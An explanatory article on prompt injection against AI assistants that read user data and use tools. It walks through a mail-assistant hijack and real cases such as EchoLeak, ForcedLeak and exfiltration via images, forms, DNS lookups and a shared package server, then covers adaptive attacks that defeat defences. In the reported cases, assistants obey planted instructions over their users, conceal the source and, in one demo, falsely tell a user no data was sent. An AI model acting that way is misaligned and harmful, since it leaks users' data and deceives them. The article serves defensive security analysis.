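# Security risks from AI assistants that act on user data, and when to remove a feature instead of hardening it

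## How an assistant can be turned against its user

An AI assistant is a language model connected to a user's data and to tools, which are functions it can call to act on the user's behalf, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page or sending a message. Companies now sell assistants that summarise inboxes, answer questions about shared documents, browse the web and reply to correspondence. Much of what these assistants read is untrusted content, meaning any text, image or file that someone other than the user or the developer could have written. A stranger who puts instructions in this content can sometimes get the assistant to carry them out with the user's access.

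A company that runs such a product can try to make the model harder to fool, restrict what the assistant can do, or remove a feature. The right choice depends on how the attack works, and the attack exploits something basic about how language models process text.

### One sequence of text

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text, and produces a likely next token, then another, until it has written a reply. That one sequence contains everything specific to the task: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any content the software has fetched.

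When a task needs a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format that names the tool and gives details, such as the recipient's address and the body of an email. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request, adds the result to the end of the model's input, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an answer for the user. The software acts with the user's permissions, usually through the user's own account, so a mail server receives valid credentials with the assistant's request and cannot determine who originated the message.

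Suppose a company gives 10,000 employees a mail assistant (all numbers in this example are illustrative). The assistant reads inboxes, shared files and web pages. It sends mail, displays images and links in its answers, and has a memory, a set of notes it keeps between conversations. An employee asks what came in overnight. The model then receives, in one sequence, the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the text of thirty emails, a dozen of them from people outside the company.

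### Prompt injection and where the idea came from

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions by placing them in content it reads. In direct injection, the instructions are in the user's own message, as when someone tries to override the instructions a developer gave a chatbot. Indirect injection places them in content the assistant fetches or receives, such as a web page or an email. The user is then the victim and may never see the instructions.

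The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a sentence but obeyed an instruction inside it instead. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name after SQL injection, a well-known attack on databases. The company Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

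At that stage the attacker was mostly the person at the keyboard. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect version, in which the attacker plants instructions in content the assistant reads. They built a test assistant on OpenAI's models that could search the web, open addresses, read and send email, look up an address book and store notes, and fed it content containing planted instructions. They also tried the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by putting instructions in the invisible comments of a web page open in the browser. The planted text steered the model in both settings, and in most cases its influence lasted for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat also acted on instructions that its filters caught when a user typed them. The paper demonstrated the attack but did not measure how often it works, and the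 models are now old, but this is still the route that matters for a mail assistant.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell who is speaking

Developers try to mark the parts of the sequence with tags that label each one as the developer's instructions, the user's words or the output of a tool, and they train the model to give these different levels of authority. The model should use text from a tool to inform its answer but never follow it as an instruction.

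Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags determine how a model internally represents the source of text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained a small classifier to predict the tag from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only to detect their effect. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user but was tagged as tool output. If the model relied on the tags, the classifier should have identified the text as tool output. Instead, across four models, it put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88% on average. The models' internal activity reflected how the text sounded more than where it came from.

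The same researchers checked whether this confusion predicts successful attacks. They placed one fixed command to leak a file inside web pages, framed it in 212 different ways, and asked an assistant to summarise the pages. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most. The probes covered only mid-sized models, so the figures may not carry over to the largest ones. The results suggest that a model can do well on known attacks and still fail on a new one because it may have learned what attacks usually look like without learning to track where text comes from.

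### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which may suggest that it can be fixed in a similar way. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website's code inserts a visitor's input directly into a query, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the query first and passing the visitor's input separately, so the database never interprets that input as a command.

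Other old vulnerabilities that let data be treated as commands got structural fixes. A table in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists memory protections for buffer overflows, parameterised queries for SQL injection, and output encoding for malicious scripts in web pages. The table lists the fix for prompt injection as "open".

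*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that the two attacks differ in kind. A database engine treats instructions and data as different things, so a fix for SQL injection can enforce that distinction. A language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, training the model to prefer its real instructions and highlighting which text is data are all attempts to add the distinction from outside. The paper's author, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, concludes that prompt injection may well never be fixed as completely as SQL injection, and proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has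 fewer. The classical version can be fixed, but for prompt injection the NCSC advises reducing the likelihood and impact, and assuming that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools.

In his original 2022 post, Willison hoped for a fix like the one for SQL injection, with a model that accepts instructions and data as separate inputs. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

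One line of research changes the model's architecture. In a standard model, a token starts with the same internal representation whether it belongs to an instruction or to an email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the representation of every token that the surrounding software labels as data, which lets the model tell instructions and data apart from its first layer onward. Averaged across several models, attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on a harder one. This shows that the marker missing from current designs could be added. The protection is still much weaker than that of a parameterised query, because a database engine cannot execute a parameter, whereas the modified model only becomes less likely to follow instructions in the data and still did so often on the harder benchmark. The models tested were also small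 by current standards and had no other safety training.

So the NCSC's argument holds for assistants as companies build them today. Without a firm boundary, nobody can promise that an attack will fail, though the success rate can still be low.

### One hijack, step by step

Return to the mail assistant, and suppose an outsider wants a confidential contract from someone in the purchasing department.

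1. The attacker writes an email that looks like a routine supplier enquiry. It also contains text that the mail program does not display but that the assistant's software passes to the model with everything else.
2. The email arrives in the employee's inbox, where it sits unopened.
3. The next morning the employee asks the assistant for a summary of unread mail. The software fetches the messages and adds them to the sequence.
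4. The hidden text resembles a request from the user to find the contract. The model emits a call to the file search tool, and the software runs the search with the employee's permissions and adds the contract to the sequence.
5. The model emits a call to the sending tool, with the contract in the body and an outside address as the recipient. The employee is allowed to send mail to outsiders, so the software sends it.
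6. The model writes the summary the employee asked for. It may well be accurate.

The fifth step is exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place where an attacker can read it. The route the data takes is called an outbound channel. Email is the most obvious one, but loading an image from a web address can also carry data out. This is a zero-click attack because the employee only used the assistant in the ordinary way. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guideline for assistants, describes nearly the same chain with a hypothetical "Email-Bot" that forwards the contents of an inbox, following instructions in a spam message.

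The employee had the right to make each request, so no permission check failed, and no password leaked. Narisetty and colleagues call prompt injection in an assistant with tools an authorization problem because, as happened here, text from a stranger triggers an action that only the user should trigger.

An attacker can also make up for a low success rate by emailing many users, which costs about as much as sending a batch of spam. If the email goes to all 10,000 users and the hijack works once in a thousand times, ten people's files leak (these numbers are again illustrative).

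### Leaks, unwanted actions and lasting changes

The stolen contract illustrates the first kind of harm, leaked data. The second kind is an unwanted action. A hijacked mail assistant could delete shared files or send phishing messages to colleagues from the employee's real address. Greshake and colleagues showed that such messages can also spread the attack. Their test assistant received an email containing malicious instructions, looked up the user's address book and forwarded the instructions to those contacts, whose own assistants might then read them.

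An assistant's answer can lead to an unwanted action even if the assistant uses no tools. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found real phishing emails aimed at both the human reader and the assistant that summarises the inbox. In one example, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority item to its summary, changing a supplier's payment details. The attack relies on an employee, who has good reason to trust the summary more than an email from a stranger, to follow the false instruction and send the payment.

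The third kind is a lasting change. Greshake and colleagues gave their test assistant a simple store of notes and exposed it to an injection that made it save part of the attack there. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from its notes. The saved text then entered the sequence again, and the attacker regained control. For the company's mail assistant, deleting the malicious email may therefore not end the incident. A false note about where a supplier's invoices should go could stay in memory for months and affect answers with no visible connection to the original message. For this reason, Narisetty and colleagues count stored memory as untrusted, alongside web pages and incoming mail.

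It is unclear how common these attacks are outside research. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it reported was. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language model applications, for the third year in a row. However, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers found ordinary phishing easier.

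### The lethal trifecta and what it leaves out

An assistant that combines private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel can be made to read something private and send it to an attacker. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its name. Removing any one of the three stops this class of attack, because the assistant then has no private data to leak, never reads the attacker's instructions, or can't send the data out. Checking for all three is a simple test for leak risk, and it appeals largely because it doesn't require guessing how an attacker will phrase things. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel.

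The mail assistant has all three because its users want it to access their files, read their incoming mail and send replies.

But the trifecta tests only for data theft, and an assistant that passes may still be open to other harms. Willison (2025) made this point about his own idea a few months later in *New prompt injection papers*, writing that it misses other, "even nastier" risks. He welcomed Meta's guideline for also counting an assistant's power to change things. A mail assistant with every outbound channel closed could still delete a folder, save a false note to memory or put a fraudulent payment request at the top of a summary. OpenAI acknowledges the last kind of risk in its help page for Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outbound requests. As Willison quotes it, an injection in a web page or an uploaded file could still affect "the behavior or accuracy of a response".

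Meta's guideline is not meant to prevent misinformation in an assistant's answers, which Meta considers one of the less serious results of prompt injection. That seems reasonable for a wrong film recommendation, but the invoice attack suggests it is the wrong default for an assistant whose users approve payments.

### Hardening, limiting and removal

Hardening makes a hijack less likely without removing any of the assistant's abilities. Developers train the model to resist planted instructions, mark fetched text as data, or filter suspicious content before the model reads it. For the mail assistant, hardening targets the fourth step of the hijack, where the model mistakes the hidden text for a request. Hardening can be quite effective. Willison describes a test of coding assistants that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest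 Claude models in a mode that spares users from approving every step. But the chance of a hijack can differ from one attack to another. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the result, and was not sure how the mode could stop an attack in which the assistant runs a malicious software package as a routine part of its task.

Limiting keeps the feature but uses ordinary code to restrict what it can reach or do. For example, the company could allow the mail assistant to send only to addresses inside the company. Hidden text might still trick the model into trying to send mail elsewhere, but the code would block it. This is called a deterministic limit, because the rule applies in the same way whatever the model has been persuaded to do. The NCSC's advice tends to favour such safeguards outside the model. But a badly drawn rule can let the same attack through every time. Anthropic's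 Claude has a tool for opening web pages, which code restricted to addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared in pages already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, got around this with a site full of links that stood for letters. By following the links in order, Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer to the site's owner.

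Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by removing the tool's ability to follow links in the pages it had opened. Removal means taking a feature away, either for everyone or for some users or situations. It can be as narrow as this, or a company can decide not to use a language model for a task at all, which David C recommends where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Removal does not depend on the model's judgement or on a rule that must anticipate every case, but honest users lose the feature too. If the company removed the sending tool from its mail assistant, the hijack above would stop at the fifth step, and 10,000 people would go back to sending their own replies. The false item in the invoice summary would still get through, because that attack never used the sending tool.

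## Listing what the assistant can read, do and send

Before a company chooses a defence for its assistant, it needs to know which attacks the assistant makes possible. Someone has to list every source of untrusted content, every store of private data, every action the assistant can take and every outbound channel. For each source, that person then works out what a stranger's text arriving there could make the assistant fetch, and what the assistant could do next. A path is a chain of steps from a stranger's text to a harm.

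It is best to trace paths on the assumption that the model follows the stranger's instructions every time. It won't, but testing can show how often it does. Anyone who guesses at this stage is likely to rule out paths that a better-worded attack could use.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw in Microsoft's assistant, lists what the attacker wants, what access the attacker has, what the victim does in ordinary work, and which safeguards the attacker must get past. For the mail assistant, the attacker wants a confidential file or a diverted payment. They can send an email, share a file or publish a web page, but they can't log in. The employee asks for a summary of new mail most mornings.

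### The mail assistant's lists and paths

The invented mail assistant can read untrusted content in incoming mail, web pages, shared files and its own memory. Shared files can contain untrusted content because employees save attachments from outsiders and paste in text from elsewhere. Private data is in the mailbox, the files the employee can open, the assistant's memory and the conversation. The assistant can send mail, open web pages, save notes and write answers. Data can leave through sent mail, requests for web pages, and the images and links that the assistant displays.

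This table traces seven of the resulting paths.

| Where the stranger's text enters | What happens next | Harm | Feature that completes the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | The assistant finds a contract and mails it to an outside address | Leaked file | Sending mail |
| Incoming email | The answer contains an image whose address carries text from the mailbox, and the employee's browser loads it | Leaked mail, with no click | Displaying images |
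| Shared file | The answer contains a link whose address carries text from other files, and the employee clicks it | Leaked files, after one click | Displaying links |
| Web page | The assistant opens a second address with text from its memory added to the end | Leaked notes | Opening web pages |
| Incoming email | The assistant mails the employee a message containing an outside image, and the employee opens it | Leaked mail | Sending mail, with a mail program that loads outside images |
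| Web page | The assistant saves a false note about a supplier | Wrong answers, possibly for months | Memory |
| Incoming email | The assistant puts a false item in its summary | Misdirected payment | None beyond reading mail and answering |

Two of these paths end with the assistant sending mail. A rule that lets it email only colleagues would block the path in the first row but not the one in the fifth.

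Developers rarely forget that email carries data out of the company, but they are more likely to miss the middle rows, where data leaves through something that wasn't built to send it.

### EchoLeak, from the email to the leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and Teams chats. Only employees can log in to it, but in January 2025 researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract data by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

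Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the attack worked. When an employee asks Copilot a question, software searches the employee's mail and files for related passages and adds them to the model's input. The malicious email had to get past a filter and then turn up in one of these searches. The filter was a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise injected instructions. The researchers phrased theirs as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the email through. To make it turn up in searches, they divided a long email into many sections, each repeating the instructions under a heading on a common office topic, such as employee onboarding or leave. Search software of this kind often splits long texts into chunks, so a question about any of these topics could add the matching section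 to the model's input.

Copilot could not send mail, so the researchers used a web address to get data out. When a program requests an address on the attacker's server, the server's log records any private text in that address, whatever the server sends back. The planted instructions told the model to pick the most sensitive information in its input, add it to the end of such an address and present the result as a link.

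Microsoft had anticipated this and removed outside links from Copilot's answers. But Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that chat programs turn into links and images. A Markdown link can put the address right beside the link's text or on a separate line with a label, and Microsoft's filter recognised only the first, more common form. The researchers used the second form to write a link that leaked data when the user clicked it. They then used the same form for an image, which leaked data without a click because a browser requests an image as soon as it displays the answer.

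The remaining safeguard was Copilot's content security policy, which includes a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not among the roughly thirty entries, most of which were Microsoft's own services, so the researchers looked for a listed domain that would forward a request. A SharePoint address did, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams address worked without any such condition. When the browser requested an image from Teams, Teams fetched a URL on the attacker's server that contained the private text. Whoever wrote the list had assumed that a Microsoft domain would return only Microsoft's content.

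The planted email also told Copilot never to refer to it, so the employee would have had no hint where the odd image came from. Anything in the model's input could leak this way, including the chat history and every document Copilot had fetched for the answer. Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May 2025, before the flaw became public on 11 June, and said it had affected no customers. Ravia adds that, as far as Aim Labs knows, a customer's administrators had no setting that could have prevented the leak. A company that buys an assistant therefore can't draw up the list from its own settings alone. It has to ask the vendor what the assistant's answers can load and from where.

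Aim Labs proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for outside text that makes a model use inside data. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, doubted that the pattern was new, given earlier leaks in other products. Copilot's history supports him. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results, as invisible characters, in a clickable link. Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon dealt with a leak in Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links. Leaking data through links was therefore publicly known well before EchoLeak, and the new part of EchoLeak was its route around each safeguard.

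### Trusted domains where strangers can collect data

EchoLeak needed a trusted server that forwards requests, but one that stores what it receives works just as well. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, had a content security policy that allowed images from docs.google.com, where Google also hosts its online forms. Anyone can create a form there and a URL that fills in and submits an answer as soon as a browser requests it.

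*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, which the security company PromptArmor published in January 2026, describes an attack that began when a user asked for a summary of recent mail. One unopened message contained instructions for the assistant to put the contents of the other messages into a web form's address and display that address as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form, and the attacker could read the emails in the form's responses. PromptArmor extracted the full contents of several sensitive emails this way and, in a single answer, parts of more than 40.

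For this list, what matters is whether a stranger can read what arrives at Google's domain, even though Google is a trustworthy company. A stranger probably can on any domain where the public can create forms, documents or storage. The type of request also misled people, because loading an image seems only to receive data. Superhuman responded quickly to the flaw, which PromptArmor reported on a Friday night, disabling the affected features on Monday and releasing a first fix on Tuesday.

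Publishing the case did not close the channel. In April 2026, PromptArmor reported the same route through Google Forms in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work (*Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*). OpenAI has since fixed it. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* records other allowed domains that accept data from strangers, in Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Google's Antigravity.

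A domain can also be safe when a developer adds it to the list and become unsafe later. Salesforce's Agentforce assistant works with a company's customer records. Some of those records come from a public web form for potential customers, so anyone can write into the database. Researchers at Noma Security put instructions in such a form. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the entry, the assistant collected other potential customers' email addresses and put them in an image URL.

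Salesforce's policy blocked images from unknown domains but still allowed my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had lapsed. Anyone could have bought it for $5, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Noma's researchers registered it and received the data. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce had patched it by 8 September, Information Security Buzz reports. According to The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce took back the domain and stopped its assistants from sending output to untrusted addresses. A list of allowed domains therefore needs to record who owns each domain and when its registration expires.

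### Tools for reading and mail that stays inside

A web search tool that opens any address the model supplies can send information out, for the same reason that images can, although a product's settings usually present web search as a way of bringing information in. PromptArmor found a second leak of this kind in Superhuman, whose assistant could fetch web pages to answer questions about current news and would open any address. An attacker could have it open an address on their own server with text from the inbox added to the end, without needing an image or a trusted domain.

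PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes the same mechanism in Rovo, the assistant for Atlassian's project-management and documentation products. A user uploaded a document with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo then opened a web address containing text from tickets and internal documents. The attack worked even when an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation, because Rovo still had the tool that opens search results. PromptArmor published the case after more than two months without a substantive reply from Atlassian, while the flaw was still open.

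Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, lets users require confirmation before its assistant makes a web request. PromptArmor recommended that setting after reporting a leak in Notion AI in December 2025. The setting makes sense only if a web request counts as sending. The mail assistant's lists also include opening web pages as both a source of untrusted content and an outbound channel.

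Mail to the user's own inbox seems even less like sending. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for longer office tasks, could send such mail without asking the user, presumably because the message would stay with its owner. Willison described in May 2026 how this leaked files. The agent could be hijacked into writing a message that contained an image from an outside server, with the user's data in the image's address. When the user opened the message, the program displaying it requested the image and so sent the data to that server. The data could include download links from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage. Some of these links work without a login, so an attacker who obtained one could download the file. An image address can hold only a limited amount of text, but a download link is short enough to fit and can lead to a document of any size.

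This is the fifth row of the mail assistant's table. The sending tool's developers had checked where the message would go, but they also needed to check what the mail program does when it displays a message.

### Code environments that seemed sealed

Many assistants can write and run code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Vendors run this code in a container, an isolated environment on their own servers, and block its access to the internet. The invented mail assistant has no such feature, but its owners might well add one to handle attached spreadsheets. A developer listing outbound channels would be tempted to write "none" for this feature.

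OpenAI described ChatGPT's container this way, and ordinary attempts to reach the internet from inside it did fail. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) shows that the container could still look up domain names. A lookup translates a name into a server's numerical address. Unless the answer is already stored, the query travels from server to server until it reaches the one controlled by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns a domain can see the names looked up under it. Code in the container could encode a fragment of a document as the first part of a name, look up that name, and repeat with the next fragment. The replies could carry commands back into the container.

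To demonstrate the leak, the researchers built a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms. ChatGPT gave an assessment, and the researchers' server received that assessment along with the patient's name. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. A custom version normally has to show the user what it is about to send to an outside service and ask for permission, but no request appeared here because the model did not treat a lookup as a data transfer.

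OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. In April, Hadad (2026) reported in *Cracks in the Bedrock* that data could leave the sandbox of AgentCore, Amazon's service for running AI agents, through domain-name lookups. Both large vendors had blocked ordinary connections but left domain-name lookups open, which nearly every computer needs.

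Check Point's second finding, published in September 2026, involved no internet connection. OpenAI ran an internal server with copies of software packages that code often depends on, so that containers would not have to download them from public sites. Containers from different accounts could not contact each other, but all of them could reach this server. Divya (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* that they could also write to it. A container could attach text to a stored package, and a container from another account could read that text. The attacker could split longer data into several pieces. Check Point compared this to a "shared clipboard".

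An attack began when the victim opened a shared conversation or a custom version of ChatGPT that contained hidden instructions. While answering an ordinary question, ChatGPT picked up a task that the attacker had left on the package server, carried it out with the victim's access and left the result on the same server. In the researchers' test, it fetched mail from the victim's Gmail account during an unrelated request, and the only trace was a "Talked to Gmail" label that appeared afterwards. Someone monitoring only traffic from OpenAI's network to outside servers would probably have missed the theft, because the attacker collected the data from inside another ChatGPT account.

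OpenAI has shut down the server. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports a further statement by Check Point that the later compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, originated in the same internal service. The package server belongs under outbound channels in the list even though it is internal, as does any other service that several users' sessions can both write to and read from.

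### How to tell that the list is incomplete

Nobody can prove that such a list is complete, but some gaps are easy to find. A list copied from a settings page is suspect because a switch may control less than its name suggests, as the Rovo case shows. It is better to give the assistant a test account, run it through ordinary tasks and record every resulting request, including those from the browser, the mail program and any code container, as well as domain-name lookups and calls to internal services. Any recorded destination missing from the list is a gap. The record will not contain channels that only an attacker would use, so someone also has to try to send a harmless marker out from inside each supposedly sealed part. Asking the assistant is no substitute for these tests, as ChatGPT's confident denial in the doctor demonstration shows.

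Output can also appear outside the chat window. For Notion, PromptArmor recommended blocking automatic images separately in pages that the assistant creates and in its mail drafts. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode had a similar gap. Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, reports that a popup could escape from the window in which ChatGPT previews web pages. OpenAI fixed this on 18 September 2026. It had designed the mode to close outbound channels and still overlooked one, which is a reason to allow for error in any list.

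The column for private data tends to be too short because people naturally list only what the user's own question would bring up, such as last night's mail. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious document gave an outsider a live, two-way connection to a Copilot session. The outsider could send a prompt, read the answer and decide what to ask next. An attacker with that kind of access can first explore what is available, so the list has to include everything the assistant can fetch.

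### Why one new connector can make a safe assistant unsafe

A connector links an assistant to another service, such as a calendar or a customer database. The harm comes from combinations of connectors, but teams usually review each new one by itself and ask whether that service is secure. PromptArmor showed this with a small sales workflow in OpenAI's Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents without programming. The workflow read enquiries from a web form, looked up customer records and sent personalised emails. Together, these routine steps let a stranger fill in the form and receive other customers' data by email.

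The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of features. The mail assistant has four sources of untrusted content, four stores of private data and four outbound channels, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations to check for leaks. Suppose the company connects a customer database that receives entries from a public form, holds private records and lets the assistant edit pages that customers can see. The database adds one item to each list, so the total rises to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The numbers are illustrative, and many combinations won't allow a leak, but one connector has nearly doubled the number of combinations to check. Most of the new ones involve features that the company had already reviewed.

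The Superhuman report describes similar flaws in two assistants from the same company. Grammarly's writing assistant displayed images from outside servers without adequate restrictions. This was a minor problem because the assistant appeared to process only the user's questions and the document they were working on, so it seldom handled a stranger's text and someone's private data together. Superhuman Go, a newer agent, could also read web pages and connect to mail, calendars and payment services. PromptArmor had a user ask it about a page of customer reviews, one of which contained an injection. The agent searched the user's Gmail for background and leaked financial figures through a one-pixel image.

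The new part need not be a connector or handle any data of its own. *ChatGPT share links bypassed sandboxes through math embeds* (O’Shei, 2026) summarises a finding by Parameter Labs about two display features in ChatGPT. One showed previews of web pages on a separate domain, where they could not access the user's account. The other drew interactive graphs on the main page, using a software library that accepted messages without checking who had sent them. The preview had been safe until the main page accepted messages from it. A page in the preview could then send the library a message and, after a few more steps, run code in the user's logged-in session and read their private chats.

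Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, analyzes a more destructive, so far hypothetical attack whose components are catastrophic only in combination. Matsuoka looks for sets of controls that together interrupt every path, and finds that neither scanning the model nor filtering its input is enough alone. The same test works on the mail assistant's table. Blocking outside images in both answers and the mail program would close the paths in the second and fifth rows. The first row would still need a limit on recipients, and the sixth a limit on what may enter memory. When the company adds the customer database, it has to trace the new rows and check whether those limits still cover them.

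## Testing how often attacks succeed

The mail assistant's table of paths assumes that the model follows every planted instruction. Testers replace that assumption with a measured rate by planting instructions in the content an assistant reads and counting how often it carries them out.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Taken alone, it favours useless products, since an assistant that can't open email will never follow an attacker's instruction in one. Testers therefore also measure usefulness without attack, which is the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completes when nobody interferes. Usefulness under attack is the share it completes correctly while an injection is present. This figure drops when an attack disrupts the user's task, even if the attacker's goal isn't achieved.

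### How an AgentDojo test works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that many later tests reuse. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has working tools and invented data, with marked places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. The benchmark includes 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same setting. The office suite, for example, has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which make 240 of the 629 total pairs.

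For each pair, the software puts an injection where the assistant will read it, lets the assistant work until it finishes, and checks the result with ordinary code. If the attacker wanted a security code sent to an outside address, the software searches the simulated outbox for that message. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to have a second language model judge the outcome, because an injection that fools the assistant might fool the judge too.

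Judges also make simpler mistakes, such as counting failed attacks as successes. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared a language-model judge with AgentDojo's code. The judge missed no successful attacks, but only 29% of the attacks on GPT-5 that it scored as successes had worked. It saw only the assistant's first response, so it could not tell when an attack failed later.

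In the 2024 results, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weak models often accepted the attacker's task but failed to complete it. The success rates themselves are out of date, but this finding still helps in interpreting newer results. A low attack success rate can be due to incompetence, which is another reason to ask for the usefulness figures.

### Why fixed attack lists mislead

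AgentDojo came with ready-made injections, and many developers tested their defences only against those. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned against this, because it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. A filter can match the wording of published injections but miss the same requests in other words. An adaptive attack is adjusted to the specific defence it faces.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their attacks all followed the same loop of proposing a text, trying it on the defended model, scoring the result and revising. They ran this loop in four ways:

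- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains another language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they score well.
- Search keeps the best attempts so far and has a language model produce variations on them.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition to break the defences by hand.

Adapted attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two defences rework the prompt, one by marking where text comes from and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted content. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters that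 scan for injections let through over 90% of adapted attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

MELON is a defence that runs the model a second time with a harmless request and compares the tool calls. It failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know about it and 95% of the time against one who had read how it works. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

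These figures are close to a worst case, because the attackers had ample computing power and, against the filters, could see a confidence score that a stranger emailing the mail assistant would not. Some of the 12 defences were also built for a different problem, in which the user is the attacker and wants forbidden content. The results still show that a failed attack is good evidence for a defence only if the attackers tried hard to break it.

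A much weaker attacker can also get through. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker that doesn't know which defence is running and learns only whether each injection worked. Over six rounds, a language model analyses why earlier versions failed and writes a new one. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model, the PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the adapted ones succeed. With another filter, ProtectAI, the success rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, whereas Nasr and colleagues had got past the same filter more than 90% of the time. A success rate depends on both the defence and the attacker, so a report that gives a rate without describing the attacker is hard to use.

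The attack success rate also depends on the underlying model. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the fixed injections only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any filter placed in front of it would have looked excellent. Testing with the defence switched off shows how much of a good result comes from the defence and how much usefulness the defence removes. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut usefulness by a quarter to a half on every model when there was no attack.

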